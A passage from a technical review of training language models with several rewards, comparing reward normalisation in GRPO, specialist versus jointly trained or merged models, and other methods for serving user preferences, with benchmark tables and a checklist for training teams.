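How an algorithm combines the rewards also matters. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO converts them to −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it produces the same numbers, although the second answer is now better on both rewards. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and add the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

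In five runs on a task that required calling software tools, separate normalisation raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Results for a 7-billion-weight model on AIME competition problems show that it reduced the conflict with length on mathematics but didn't remove it.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
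|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards added, then normalised | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Rewards normalised separately, length rewarded only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last row shows that redesigning a reward can help more than adjusting its weight. These experiments compare ways of mixing rewards and don't compare the resulting models with models trained on a single reward, so they don't show whether training on correctness alone would have produced an even more accurate model.

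*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that if an algorithm adds the rewards before normalising them, answers with the same total get the same update, whatever trade-off they make between the rewards. That is fine for a user who cares only about the weighted sum. Normalising each reward separately has the side effect of increasing a reward's effective weight on prompts where it varies little. A mixture can therefore lose to specialists, or beat them, partly because of how the algorithm scales the rewards.

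### Specialists and joint training in reasoning models

Two papers from 2026 directly compare specialists with joint training on tasks with checkable answers. Each objective is a domain with its own prompts, such as mathematics or coding, so a model rarely has to trade one reward against another within the same answer. This makes joint training easier than it would be with objectives such as relevance and completeness, which can conflict within one answer.

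*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five specialists, each trained for 400 steps from the same 4-billion-parameter model, with one joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all five domains. The joint model beat the matching specialist on six of nine benchmarks, including AIME 2024, where it scored 81.2% against the mathematics specialist's 77.7%. The coding specialist did better on both programming tests. Joint training used 64% of the computing time of the five specialist runs, or 58.3% of the time of those runs plus a further run to combine the specialists.

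Merged pairs of specialists also outscored some of the specialists in their own domains. The merging method, Ties-merging, keeps only the largest weight changes and drops those that go against the direction of most models' changes. Adding the coding specialist raised the mathematics specialist's AIME 2024 score from 77.7% to 80.3%, but adding the science specialist lowered it to 75.1%. Without any merging, the mathematics specialist outscored the science specialist on a set of graduate-level science questions, 58.5% to 53.8%. The benchmark questions differ from the training data, so these results show how well training generalises, not whether a specialist reached the maximum of its training reward.

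Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared four approaches using the same data. The table below shows scores, in per cent, for their larger model, which has 8 billion weights. In the distillation column, one student model learned to imitate whichever specialist matched each prompt's domain.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Matching specialist | Merged weights | Joint training | Distillation |
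|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 14.6 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 46.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 |

Joint training beat the mathematics specialist by 7.3 points, even though it used fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 versus 38,400). Some of the gain probably came from training on science, since the science specialist also improved at mathematics. But the joint run lasted 800 steps, and the specialists stopped after 300, while they were still improving, so a longer mathematics run might have closed part of the gap.

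The instruction-following specialist beat both the merged model and the joint model by about five points. Training on the other domains hardly improved this skill, and only 19% of the joint run's prompts targeted it. Distillation matched the specialist on this skill but didn't surpass the specialists on average, as expected from a method that rewards imitation.

The merged model is also an extrapolation. Wu and colleagues added 0.6 times each of the five specialists' changes to the starting model, so the merging coefficients are 0.6 for each specialist and −2 for the starting model. The specialists' changes were almost perpendicular, as in the *WARP* experiments. If they were also equally long, the merged change was about 1.34 times (0.6 × √5) as long as each specialist's change. A plain average, with a coefficient of 0.2 per specialist, scored only 17.5% on AIME 2026.

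A coefficient of 0.6 also roughly predicts the instruction-following result. If the other specialists contribute nothing and the score rises in proportion to the change in weights, the merged model should keep 60% of the instruction-following specialist's gain on IFBench. It kept 66% in the larger model and 57% in the smaller one. The merged model kept a larger share of the gains in mathematics, science and coding because those specialists also raised scores in one another's subjects.

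These results favour joint training or merging over using each specialist model on its own when the domains are related. For an objective that gains nothing from the others, a specialist is still the safer choice, or at least a useful teacher for distillation.

### Other ways to serve many preferences

The main alternatives differ in how much they cost to train and run, and in how a user controls them.

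| Method | Training for n rewards | Models run per answer | How preferences enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per preference | 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three | 1 | Choice among trained models |
| Rewarded soups, personalized soups | n runs | 1 | Merging coefficients |
| Bone Soups | n runs, or 1.6n with the search for b | 1 | Merging coefficients, some negative |
| MOD | n runs | n | Weights on the models' predictions |
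| RiC | One model, in two supervised stages | 1 | Numbers in the prompt |
| Preference-conditioned policies | One model trained over many preferences | 1 | Preference weights as an input |

Personalized soups (Jang et al., 2023) train one specialist per objective and merge them using the user's preference weights, so they make the same assumption about specialists as rewarded soups. Preference-conditioned policies, such as Panacea and conditional language policies, avoid separate specialists, but adding an objective generally requires retraining the shared model.

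MOD offers fine control without assuming that weights can be averaged, but with three objectives it needs about three times the computation for every answer, so it suits a team that is still exploring preferences better than a service with many users. RiC takes little compute to run, but the model has to learn what the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 in a prompt means, and Xie and colleagues attribute its weaker control to this. A separate training run for each preference makes sense when there are only two or three settings to serve.

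### A check for teams that train specialists

A team that already has single-reward models can measure how far they fall short of optimal for their rewards before changing how it trains them. Most of the work is generating and scoring answers.

1. Sweep the coefficients on both sides of the specialist. Keep between 0.7 and 1.5 times its change from the starting model, then separately try coefficients from −0.3 to 0.3 on another specialist, with the rest on the first. If a second run on the same reward exists, average the two runs as well.
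2. Choose the best coefficients on one set of prompts and score the chosen model on another.
3. Compare the merged model with specialists that have about the same KL divergence.
4. Repeat the training with at least three seeds, choosing the coefficients again each time. If three specialists score 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4, a merged model's lead of 0.1 could easily be luck.
5. Inspect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as answer length, language, refusals and performance on unrelated tasks.

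If extrapolating past the specialist's weights gives the best model, a longer run or a weaker KL penalty is worth trying. If averaging two runs on the same reward helps as much as adding another objective's specialist, the problem is more likely noise, and the team can keep training one model per objective. Training on a mixture of rewards is worthwhile when adding the other objective's specialist helps more than adding a second run does, and the advantage remains at equal KL divergence.

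Checking how a merged model behaves can change which coefficient looks best from scores alone. When Wu and colleagues raised the coefficient on all five specialists from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy improved, but the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. The share of answers containing a separate reasoning trace, which the model was supposed to omit, rose from almost none to about 66%. They chose 0.6 to limit this, although at that value the merged model's answers were already longer than the specialists'.

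Joint training can also make a model worse at judging its own solutions. In *To Mix or To Merge*, each model judged its own solutions after rereading the full reasoning. The jointly trained model scored 58.1 on average, compared with 83.3 for the starting model and 82.3 for the merged specialists. The benchmark scores did not reflect this decline.
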